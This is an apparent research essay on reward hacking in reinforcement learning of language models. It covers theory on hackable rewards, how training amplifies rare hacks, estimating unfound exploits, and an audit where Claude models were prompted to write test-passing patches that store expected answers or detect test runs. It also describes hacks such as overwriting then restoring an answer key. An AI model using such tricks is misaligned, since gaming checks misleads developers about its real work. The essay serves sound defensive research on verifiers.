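Suppose function *g* passes its result to function *h*, and a test has exposed a fault in *g*. On that test, *h* receives a wrong value. A second fault, in *h*, hides the first only if the faulty *h* turns this wrong value into the output that the correct program would have given. If *h* has *m* possible inputs and *n* possible outputs, there are *n*ᵐ possible versions of *h*, and *n*ᵐ⁻¹ of them do this. The chance of masking is therefore

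*n*ᵐ⁻¹ / *n*ᵐ = 1/*n*.

Here, *n* counts possible outputs, not inputs. Masking is rare for a function that returns a byte, where *n* is 256, but if the function returns yes or no, *n* is 2 and a random second fault would hide the first fault half the time.

Loops don't change this result. Suppose 1/*n* of the wrong values look right after one pass. On the next pass, 1/*n* of those still look right, and so do 1/*n* of the values that looked wrong before. The total is 1/*n*² + (*n* − 1)/*n*² = 1/*n*. Longer chains don't change it either, because Gopinath and colleagues merge each correct function with a faulty neighbour. They disagree with How Tai Wah on this point.

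This calculation still treats all versions of *h* as equally likely. Gopinath and colleagues argue that masking should also be rare among realistic faults, because about 90% of faults involve fewer than ten tokens of code, and a slightly altered *h* will usually give much the same wrong output as before. They couldn't attach probabilities to this argument, so they tested it empirically. They had reason to check, because work they cite by Androutsopoulos and co-authors found that internal errors failed to reach the output in one test out of ten.

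The theory leaves out faults that can't be separated. The Python line `x, y = y, x` swaps two variables. If a programmer changes both names on the right-hand side, the line becomes `x, y = x, y` and does nothing. Either change alone would copy one variable over the other. Two functions run in sequence, each containing one of the changes, can't reproduce the combined result, so Gopinath and colleagues count it as a new fault. When two faults are separable and involve no loop, the program can fail only on inputs where at least one of them would fail alone. Inseparable faults can cause failures on quite different inputs, which tests for the individual faults may not include.

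Gopinath and colleagues measured masking in 25 Java libraries from the Apache Commons project. They undid past changes, one at a time, in the latest version of each library, kept the reversals that made at least one test fail, and combined these into 1,126 random pairs. About 99.9% of the tests that had failed on the individual reversals still failed on the pairs, and every pair failed at least one of those tests.

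They then combined up to 64 reversals in a single mathematics library, and the ratio was still about 99%. For combinations of 64 faults, an average of 220 tests failed on the individual faults. Three of those passed on the combination, and about two other tests failed only on the combination, which suggests that inseparable faults are about as rare as masking. The result was very different in one small library, where two-thirds of the tests that failed on individual faults passed when the faults were paired, but that library had only five usable reversals to combine.

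Gopinath and colleagues discarded every reversal that the tests didn't catch. Their ratio therefore shows that detection usually persists when faults combine, but not whether the tests were designed to catch the right faults.

### Real faults and the limits of an operator list

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) addresses that question using 230,000 mutants and 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, Just and colleagues compared two test suites that differed only by one test, which exposed the bug. If that test also killed mutants that the other tests had missed, they counted the bug as coupled to those mutants. In such cases, a developer working through the surviving mutants would have had a reason to write the test.

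By this measure, 73% of the bugs were coupled to mutants from commonly used operators. Another 25 bugs needed stronger versions of existing operators and 7 needed new operators, together about a tenth of the total. The remaining 63, more than 17%, had no suitable operator. Most of these came from a wrong algorithm, which developers fixed by rewriting or modifying it. In one of the subtler cases, a program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero, but a computer can return zero as the product of two non-zero numbers if the result is too large or too small to store.

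The coupling was often weak. The extra test killed an average of 28 more mutants when it ran code that no other test had reached, but an average of only 2 more when it ran only code that the suite already covered. In 40% of the latter cases, it killed no additional mutants. For many bugs, then, coupling depends on whether the operator list happens to include one or two particular changes.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found that suites that killed more mutants tended to detect more real bugs. In four of the five programs, mutation score was a better guide to real-bug detection than the share of code the tests ran. Papadakis and co-authors reported in 2018 that the correlation weakens once the number of tests is held constant. Larger suites tend to kill more mutants and detect more bugs, so part of the raw correlation reflects suite size.

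Gay and Salahirad (2023) set a stricter standard in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* They called a mutant strongly coupled to a bug only if it failed exactly the tests that the bug failed, and for the same reasons. They used 31 operators to make 32,002 mutants for 144 bugs, and changed only lines that the developers' fixes had touched, where mutants were most likely to resemble the bugs. About 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled, and 74 of the bugs had at least one strongly coupled mutant. In a compiler, 6 of 22 bugs did.

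Those results don't contradict the 73%, because Gay and Salahirad wanted mutants that could substitute for a bug. A mutant that doesn't resemble the bug can still be useful if any test that kills it also exposes the bug. The overall 10% also depends heavily on the choice of operators, since one operator produced more than half of the mutants.

These studies show a weakness unrelated to masking. Mutation operators alter existing code, so they rarely produce the kind of fault that comes from choosing the wrong method. Hack transformations have the same limitation because they start from correct solutions, so a suite built from them may contain nothing like a hack that reaches the reward by a wholly different route. The 17% figure is for Java bugs and can't be applied to hacks, but it shows that a list of sensible small changes can miss a sizeable class of faults.

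### Faults made by accident and faults kept by reward

For hacks, coupling would mean that a verifier which rejects every simple hack also rejects most combinations of them.

Suppose a function returns a byte, and a second fault has a 1 in 256 chance of hiding the first on each test. Of a million random pairs of faults, about 3,900 would pass one test, 15 would pass two independent tests, and 0.06 would pass three. Three tests would therefore almost certainly catch a double fault that a programmer made by accident.

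These figures apply to combinations that somebody writes without regard to the tests. During training with one test, only the 3,900 in a million that pass earn reward and become more likely, so the share that passes at the start is a poor guide to the share that passes after training. The same goes for the 99% in the experiments on mutants. A programmer is unlikely to write one of the surviving 1% by accident, but 1% of 50 million pairs is half a million programs, and the policy has to find only one that training can reinforce.

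Three tests make the search harder, but how much harder depends on the reward. If the policy gets no reward until it passes all three, it needs an average of about 16.8 million random attempts to succeed once. If it gets partial credit for each test, it can find a change that passes the first test in about 256 attempts, keep it, and work on the second, so the whole search takes about 768. This assumes the policy can pass one test without spoiling its result on another, as it can when it stores answers one at a time. Drawing new tests for every response, as in the polynomial case, would remove most of the advantage of partial credit.

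In a 1980 experiment called "beat the system", Budd and colleagues tested whether a deliberate search could defeat mutation testing. An expert who knew all 25 errors in 11 faulty programs tried to write test data that killed the mutants but on which the faulty program still gave correct answers. This was impossible for 20 of the errors, whereas covering every branch would have guaranteed catching only 8. The other 5 could escape, including a subtle bug in a published program called FIND. Ordinary mutation testing had easily exposed the same bug in earlier experiments, when nobody was trying to hide it.

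That expert chose tests for a fixed set of faults, whereas a policy varies the faults while the tests stay fixed. The experiment is also small, and the expert had an understanding of the system that a policy lacks at the start of training. Even so, the experiment shows that a test method can do well against accidental errors and still have gaps that a determined searcher can exploit.

Gopinath and colleagues' argument that realistic faults seldom mask one another doesn't carry over either. It depends on the faulty code being close to correct, but reward doesn't favor a nearly correct solution over anything else that scores just as high.

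### Tests with a common blind spot

The figure of 0.06 also assumes that the tests are independent, so that passing one makes a faulty function no more likely to pass the next. Tests often aren't independent. For example, the three tests of the `larger` function all used non-negative numbers, so the `abs(a)` mutant passed all three with a single change and no masking.

If tests share even a small weakness, multiplying their individual pass rates can underestimate how many combinations pass them all. Suppose one combination in a thousand exploits a weakness that all three tests share. About 1,000 of a million combinations would then pass all three, and the same 1,000 would pass 300 more tests with that weakness.

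Verifiers have many such common parts. Their tests may use the same code to extract an answer, the same function to compare it with the key, and the same environment to run the submission. A hack that defeats the comparison gets past every test that relies on it. In the Gaia2 case, the agent had learned to overwhelm a language model, so extra test cases sent to that model would probably have had the same weakness. A check that works differently, such as the style check the Gaia2 developers added, is more useful here than many more tests of the same kind.

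### Faults in the verifier itself

The coupling effect is more likely to hold for bugs in the verifier, because those are accidental. If it does, probes that expose each simple bug should also expose most combinations of bugs.

However, a verifier usually returns only "accept" or "reject", so *n* is 2 in Gopinath and colleagues' formula, and a random second bug would hide the first from a given probe half the time. For example, a mathematics verifier might wrongly read the first number in a response instead of the final answer, and a second bug might make it reject any response above a certain length. If the developer's probe for the first bug happens to be too long, the verifier rejects it because of its length, and the first bug goes undetected. A policy that writes short responses can still exploit that bug.

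Several probes for the same weakness help if they differ in length, format and wording. Ten independent probes would reduce the chance of complete masking from one half to 1 in 1,024. This fits How Tai Wah's advice against trimming a test suite until only one test catches each fault. Besides the verdict, the developer can inspect the answer that the verifier extracted. An extracted answer can take many values, so a second bug is much less likely to make it look right by chance.

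### Hacks built from known steps

Coupling is most likely to carry over when a hack contains a step that the verifier already detects and the agent can't later remove the evidence. For example, an agent might overwrite an answer key, earn credit, and then restore the original file. A check of the final files would find nothing wrong, because the last step masks the first. A log that the agent can't edit would still include the overwrite, whatever other steps the agent added. A verifier that uses such a log could reject many combinations of steps that its developer never listed.

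Stopping a run at the first violation has a similar effect. Gopinath and colleagues showed that coupling is stronger when some faulty runs crash or fail an internal check before the program finishes, because later code can't mask the error. An agent whose run ends when it touches a protected file has no later steps in which to hide the violation.

This protection covers only hacks that contain a recognisable step. Two steps can each be acceptable alone but form a hack together, much like the two changes to the swap. For example, one step might save a file that the task allows, and the other might read a file that the agent is allowed to read, but together they put an answer where it should not be. A check on each step would pass both. The protection also would not cover a hack that uses none of the known steps.

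A developer could measure the coupling of known hacks much as Gopinath and colleagues measured it for faults, by combining hacks that the verifier rejects into pairs and calculating what share of the pairs it still rejects. A high share would be evidence about random pairs, but a policy trained against that verifier could still settle on a pair that it accepts. To find out whether the verifier also rejects unfamiliar hacks, the developer would need probes from families left out of the suite. Researchers have tried this method with mutants of GPU code.

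## What optimisation against the reward does to undetected errors

The harm from a verifier's undetected errors depends on how training changes the policy. Theory can help answer whether a reward that contains any error is safe to optimise, and how much more common training can make a hack that starts out rare.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what the developers want, with a proxy reward, which the training algorithm uses. Let *J*₁(π) be the average true reward of policy π and *J*₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

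*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, the proxy prefers the worse policy. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the room it leaves out is never worth more than a room it counts. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points together.

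The robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. A language model can vary the probability of each output continuously, and the first theorem covers such cases. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes at least one policy along with all policies whose probabilities differ slightly from that one's. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial (it gives every policy the same score) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order).

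If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over policies that may behave differently over time, they rank all those policies alike. To prove this, start with the best policy and the worst policy, which the two rewards share. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any policy π has the same true reward as the mixture with λ = *a* and the same proxy reward as the mixture with λ = *b*. If *a* and *b* differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the rewards hackable. So *a* equals *b* for every policy, and both rewards give the same ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more visual argument that some small step raises one reward and lowers the other unless both increase fastest in the same direction everywhere.

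A single false positive makes a verifier hackable on the set of all policies. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer to a prompt and one wrong answer. A policy that is right half the time and otherwise rejected earns an average reward of 0.5, while a policy that is never right but gives the accepted wrong answer 60% of the time earns 0.6.

The theorem still holds when the set is narrowed to plausible policies. Skalse and colleagues show this for policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy and for policies that are nearly deterministic, and an Alignment Forum post, *defining and characterising reward hacking*, extends it to policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy. Keeping a model close to its starting point therefore doesn't make an imperfect verifier unhackable, though it can limit the damage. If the verifier accepts all correct answers and no policy in the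 set hacks with probability above ε, switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy reward can lower accuracy by at most ε.

The second theorem is more encouraging. For any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the 2022 version, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the counts do all lie on one line, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in reverse, or all equal, so no such proxy exists.

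The second theorem assumes a finite set of policies, but a finite probe suite limits only the number of tests. The theorem also shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that a given verifier is one. Even an unhackable verifier can give full reward to a hack. Suppose there is one prompt and three policies, one that always gives the correct answer, one that always gives the hack, and one that always gives an answer the verifier rejects. The verifier scores the first two equally, and it still counts as unhackable because it never scores a worse policy above a better one. With two prompts it becomes hackable, because a policy that hacks both earns more than one that solves one and has its answer to the other rejected.

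Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, because it counts tiny disagreements and excellent policies with low proxy reward that training would never reach. They write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking." A hackable reward may also be easy to repair. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that correcting the reward for a few transitions can be enough to restore near-optimal behaviour. Their method finds those transitions by training a policy on the flawed reward and asking people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy.

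### Hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that hacking is inevitable, not merely possible. They adapt an economic model from 1991 in which Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang start from five axioms:

- The quality of an output has *N* dimensions, with *N* at least 2.
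- The evaluation covers only *K* of them, with *K* less than *N*.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.
- With *T* tools, there are at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 dimensions, because a fixed share α of tool pairs interact.

They also assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of quality dimensions. If the developer gives dimension *i* the weight *w*ᵢ and the evaluation gives it *r*ᵢ, the agent's weight is λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ when the evaluation covers that dimension and (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ when it doesn't, where λ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's own goals, drives the agent.

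Their first proposition, which follows from the first four axioms and this assumption, is that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than the best allocation would, and total quality is lower. For example, suppose two dimensions are equally important but only one is measured, quality in each is the square root of effort, all *w* and *r* equal 1, and λ = 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5, so it spends 80% of its effort on the measured dimension instead of the optimal 50%, and total quality falls by about 5%.

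The second proposition is that if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions that the evaluation covers falls towards zero as tools are added. With α = 0.1 and one check per tool, coverage is 69% for 10 tools, 17% for 100 and 2% for 1,000.

Wang and Huang's conclusion that hacking then grows more severe without limit doesn't follow from what they prove. If the evaluation covers nothing, the agent's weights are all (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ, which are proportional to the developer's weights, so there is no distortion. In a version of the square-root example with many dimensions, quality loss peaks at 5.7% when the evaluation covers a third of them, and is only about 1% at 2% coverage.

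The axioms can be disputed too, although Wang and Huang chose them to be undeniable. They concede that formal verification could cover every dimension. The fifth axiom fails if each new tool interacts with only a few others, and one log of all file changes might check many tool pairs at once. Effort on a measured dimension can also improve an unmeasured one, and they accept that this would weaken the effect without removing it.

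Their argument against a single overall score is less convincing. They claim that one number covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator, but the developer's objective in their model is itself a single number. An agent rewarded with exactly that number would allocate its effort perfectly, so a single score can work if it reflects everything the developer values.

Both propositions assume a fixed evaluation, so they don't apply to an agent that overwrites an answer key. For agents that weaken their own evaluation, Wang and Huang only conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more from making its work hard to assess than from doing it well, and that greater capability could then leave the developer worse off. They give a partial argument for the first conjecture but don't prove that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with capability.

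### How far training can amplify a rare hack

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting model. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt, training then tries to maximise

Σ π(*y*)*r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for output *y* and π₀ is the starting model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total, so *r*(*y*) − β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives

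π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this standard result as a baseline and describes training at the optimum as a filter that multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. Correct answers and hacks with equal reward therefore keep their original ratio. The table shows three cases with rewards of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1.

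| Correct at start | Hack at start | Correct at optimum | Hack at optimum | Hacks among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 98.6% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 6.4% | 64.4% | 91% |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 | 2.2% | 100% |

The first two cases start with the same hack at the same probability and differ only in task difficulty. A missed hack therefore matters most on prompts the starting model can almost never solve.

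The third case is close to the limit of what training can do at this optimum. With rewards of 0 or 1, *Z* is at least 1, so no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. At β = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, which is enough to raise a region's probability from one in a million to about 2%. To keep missed hacks below 1% of outputs on every such prompt, their combined starting probability must be below about one in 2.2 million. A thousand different hacks that each start at one in a billion would together exceed that. Sampling from the starting model can help estimate this probability, but it takes many samples.

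The bound is very sensitive to β. Halving β to 0.05 squares the maximum factor, raising it to about 485 million, and the one-in-a-million region can then reach a probability of 99.8%. Without the penalty, there is no useful bound.

The share of hacks across a whole training set can rise even when the ratio at each prompt stays fixed. Suppose the first two cases in the table are two prompts in one training set. Before training, nearly all accepted outputs come from the easier prompt, and hacks make up about 2% of the total. At the optimum, the harder prompt contributes many more accepted outputs, and the share of hacks rises to 38%. Li and colleagues therefore measure hacking prompt by prompt.

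### When the hacked share grows

Real training usually doesn't reach this optimum. It takes a limited number of steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and can reinforce only the outputs it samples. Egashira and colleagues, for example, generated 256 responses per step. At that rate, a one-in-a-million output would appear about once in 3,900 steps, unless training on other outputs made it more likely. Whether a policy finds a hack can therefore depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a language-model judge in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty outputs.

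Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study how the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes during training. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume exact gradient steps of infinitesimal size and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Their simplest policy has one adjustable score for each of three responses: a correct answer, a hack and a rejected answer. If these have probabilities *p*_G, *p*_H and *p*_N, the logarithm of *p*_H/*p*_G changes at the rate

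*p*_N(*p*_H − *p*_G).

The hacked share grows only if the hack is already more likely than the correct answer. In the first case in the table, the share would fall below 1%, and in the second it would rise above 91%. Without a penalty, this kind of training increases any lead the starting model gives one accepted answer over another.

In a neural network, changing the probability of one response affects others. Let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the directions in which changing the network's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. If *q* is the share of hacks among accepted outputs, that share grows exactly when

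(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q*‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it increases with *q*, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. This could happen if learning the expected answer format helped hacks more than it helped honest work. If the first term is negative enough, the hacked share shrinks.

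Accuracy can improve even as the hacked share grows, if the verifier accepts enough additional correct answers. In a small simulated task, accuracy rose throughout when hacks started at 10% of accepted outputs, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when they started at 50%.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. At the KL-penalised optimum, hacks and correct answers would have remained about equally common. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

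Moya and colleagues prove that if the only feedback comes from the verifier, training produces the same record whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Knowledge of the task can distinguish the two cases. When the team checked a random quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust training, accuracy reached 95.2%.

### Hacks that work on many prompts

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a reward on one prompt changes its behaviour on others. Li and colleagues isolated this effect using 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a transformer small enough to calculate the probability of each of the 100 possible answers at every step. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from 1 to all 64, without changing the verifier's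 false-positive rate.

Before training, hacks made up about 13% of accepted answers, averaged over problems. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this to 2.5%. When one wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the average after training was 16%, but the ten runs varied so much that this isn't clearly an increase. With a learning rate three times as high, the share in this second case rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Training at that rate still suppressed the single-problem hacks.

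This happens because training compares each response with the average reward. Training on a problem where the wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. The strength of each problem's influence depends on how often the model gives that answer there. In a simplified version of the theory, the combined influence of other problems favours a hack when the share of problems where it is accepted, weighted by how often the model uses it on each, exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. As the pass rate rises, training can begin to suppress a hack that it amplified earlier. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the effect.

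The suppression isn't reliable. At the two highest learning rates, training amplified even the single-problem hacks. A strong KL penalty also removed the benefit by holding the model to its original ratio of hacks to correct answers. For single-problem hacks, a penalty of β = 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

These results suggest that developers should first fix the false positives that a model already produces on many prompts. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed a wrong answer that worked on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that each worked on one problem. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second at the standard learning rate, and 38 points higher at the faster one. Sharing of a wrong answer between problems explains little of the 8-point gap but probably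 most of the 38-point gap. The verifier's reward was at least 97.3% in every case, so it would not have shown the difference.

Removing only some of a verifier's false positives can make training outcomes worse. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, accuracy levelled off when the verifier wrongly accepted a symmetric range of answers around the correct one, but it could collapse under an asymmetric pattern with a lower error rate. The number of false positives a probe suite has removed is therefore a poor guide to how training will turn out.

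It is unclear how far the results on sharing extend to large models. Li and colleagues planted the hacks in the starting model instead of waiting for the policy to discover them, and a shared hack was always the same two-digit answer. Stored answers in a programming task differ between prompts, but the method of storing them is the same. If a large model learns the method, a hack that looks specific to each task could spread like a universal one.

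## Estimating how many exploits remain unfound

A developer who has found some of a verifier's exploits will want to know how many are left and how likely a model is to use them. Ecologists have a similar problem. They can't catch every insect in a forest, so they estimate how many species they have missed from the ones they have caught. Software testers have borrowed these methods to estimate what their tests have missed. Developers can apply them to exploits too, but the estimate depends on who or what is searching.

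### Good-Turing and Chao

In the early 1940s, Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wondered how many new species another two years would bring. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a related problem while breaking German ciphers. Their Good-Turing estimator gives the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen species, which statisticians call the missing mass.

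The estimated probability that the next observation belongs to a new species is *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. If an ecologist catches 1,000 butterflies and 30 species appear only once, the next butterfly has about a 3% chance of belonging to a new species.

To see why this works, suppose each observation is an independent draw that yields species *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. After *n* draws, the expected missing mass is Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, and the expected number of species seen exactly once is Σ *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second sum by *n* gives the expected value of the estimate, Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 draws. The estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/*n*.

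A single estimate can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*n*).

At 95% confidence, this margin is half a percentage point for a million observations but 16 points for the 1,000 butterflies.

Chao's estimator concerns the number of unseen species instead of their probability. If *f*₂ species appeared exactly twice, it puts the number of unseen species at *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) or more. Suppose a rare species turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size. It then appears zero times, once or twice with probabilities of about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all species and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

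(expected *f*₁)² ≤ (expected unseen) × 2(expected *f*₂),

which rearranges to Chao's formula. The two sides are equal only if every species has the same λ. If some species are far rarer than others, many more may be missing than the formula suggests.

### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimators to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and its species can be anything the tester hopes to discover, such as a new path through the code. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of treating each mutant as a species, so the estimated total is the number of mutants the tests could eventually kill.

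In one demonstration, Böhme fuzzed an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. Chao's formula gave 447²/140, or about 1,400 unseen paths, which meant the fuzzer had found roughly 78% of all paths. After 24 hours, the estimated chance of a new path was below one in a million, and the fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of paths. By the end of the week, it had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408. The 12-hour estimate of nearly 6,400 paths in total was therefore probably too high, even though Chao's formula gives a lower bound on average.

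The library never crashed, so an input that crashed it would have belonged to an unseen species. This makes the missing mass an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. That limit is more informative than Dijkstra's remark that testing can't show the absence of bugs, but it applies only to errors that the testing tools can recognise and inputs that this fuzzer can generate. If a bug needs a larger file than the fuzzer ever produces, the fuzzer will never find it, and the counts won't reflect it.

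### When the search learns from its discoveries

The estimators assume that each species has a fixed probability. Many fuzzers violate this assumption because they save inputs that reached new code and produce variations on them, which makes similar discoveries more likely. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy more likely to produce outputs that resemble its past successes.

Böhme tested the estimators with a fuzzer of this kind on six programs. For the image library, the estimated total was too low for the first 18 hours because the number of paths seemed to level off and then rose suddenly. Such a jump can happen when a fuzzer happens to generate one particular value, such as a file identifier, that lets it reach a whole region of code. The errors shrank in longer runs, and Böhme concluded that the estimators were still useful.

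Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk when the search adapts, because the chance of finding a given bug rises over time. A tester who stops once the estimate looks low enough might have needed to search orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes new estimators to correct this underestimate.

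Good-Turing can also overestimate the chance of finding something new. A single run of a program covers many pieces of code, some of which always occur together. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth run is the first to enter a long branch, and the number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate then rises from 0.04 to 10.21 new pieces per run, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. Three of the first hundred runs do, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's. The same problem could arise with exploits, since an agent that learns to write to a protected folder may gain dozens of them at once.

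One proposed rule is to trust the estimates once species seen once no longer outnumber those seen twice, on the theory that feedback then has little left to contribute. Before running any experiments, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) published a plan to test this rule in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They intend to compare fuzzers with and without feedback, and to use artificial programs in which they know how much code is reachable. They warn that the bias may not shrink steadily and could grow again.

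### An audit of 49 programming tasks

To use these estimators on a verifier, a developer needs to know how often repeated searches find the same weaknesses. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides such data for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a report of a bug or missing feature and writes a patch (a set of code changes). The verifier accepts the patch if the project's tests pass.

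Rajan asked a language model to write up to three patches per task that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan gave the model the report, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and warned it not to submit that fix. Rajan then ran the patches against the tests.

A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the reference fix. A program first looked for patches whose text was essentially the same as the reference fix. For the rest, a second model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference fix, dropped any input whose result varied, and ran it on the attacker's patch. If a passing patch gave a different result from the reference fix on any remaining input, Rajan counted the task as hackable.

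The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, proposed 127 patches, of which 25 passed, on 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the reference fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22%. Some hacks stored the answers the tests expected, while others behaved correctly only when they detected a test running. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked more than twice as many tasks.

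| Attacker | Hackable tasks in each run (of 49) | Tasks with a difference on an input described in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28, 29, 28 | 12, 11, 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 14, 18, 15 | 5, 7, 3 |

Across its three runs with the original prompt, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 different tasks.

The table's last column is a stricter count, because a patch that behaves differently in some unmentioned case may be a legitimate alternative. A person read the older attacker's patches and found clear hacks on 8 tasks, but nobody read the newer attacker's 179 differing patches. The comparison can also miss hacks, since a dozen inputs may not reveal a difference.

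When Sonnet 5.5 was not shown the reference fix, it often solved the problem by accident, and 28 of its 91 passing patches matched that fix. Rajan suggests that it may have memorised some of the fixes, or that the shortest passing patch is often the correct one.

Hackable tasks are also easier for models in general. Sonnet 5.5 had hacked 29 tasks at least twice. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models passed those tasks 31 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap is probably because the tasks are easier to pass by any means, though a modest difference remained after Rajan allowed for this.

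Rajan also examined R2E-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents. Sonnet 4 hacked between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks. The count is uncertain because Rajan had saved only excerpts of some patches and couldn't run them to check. A larger check covered agent runs that the R2E-Gym developers had used as training data because they had passed the tests. Of the 485 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, a model reviewer judged 26 (5.4%) to be wrong. The figure was 6.9% for a similar dataset called SWE-smith. Agents in these datasets were trying to solve the tasks, so even ordinary attempts can produce wrong answers that earn reward.

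Repairing such tests is error-prone. A model wrote new tests to block the hacks, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result wrongly rejected the reference fix.

### How complete was the search?

Rajan doesn't estimate how many hackable tasks remain unfound, but the published counts allow a rough calculation. The calculation treats each hackable task as a species and each run by Sonnet 5.5 as a trap that catches several species at once.

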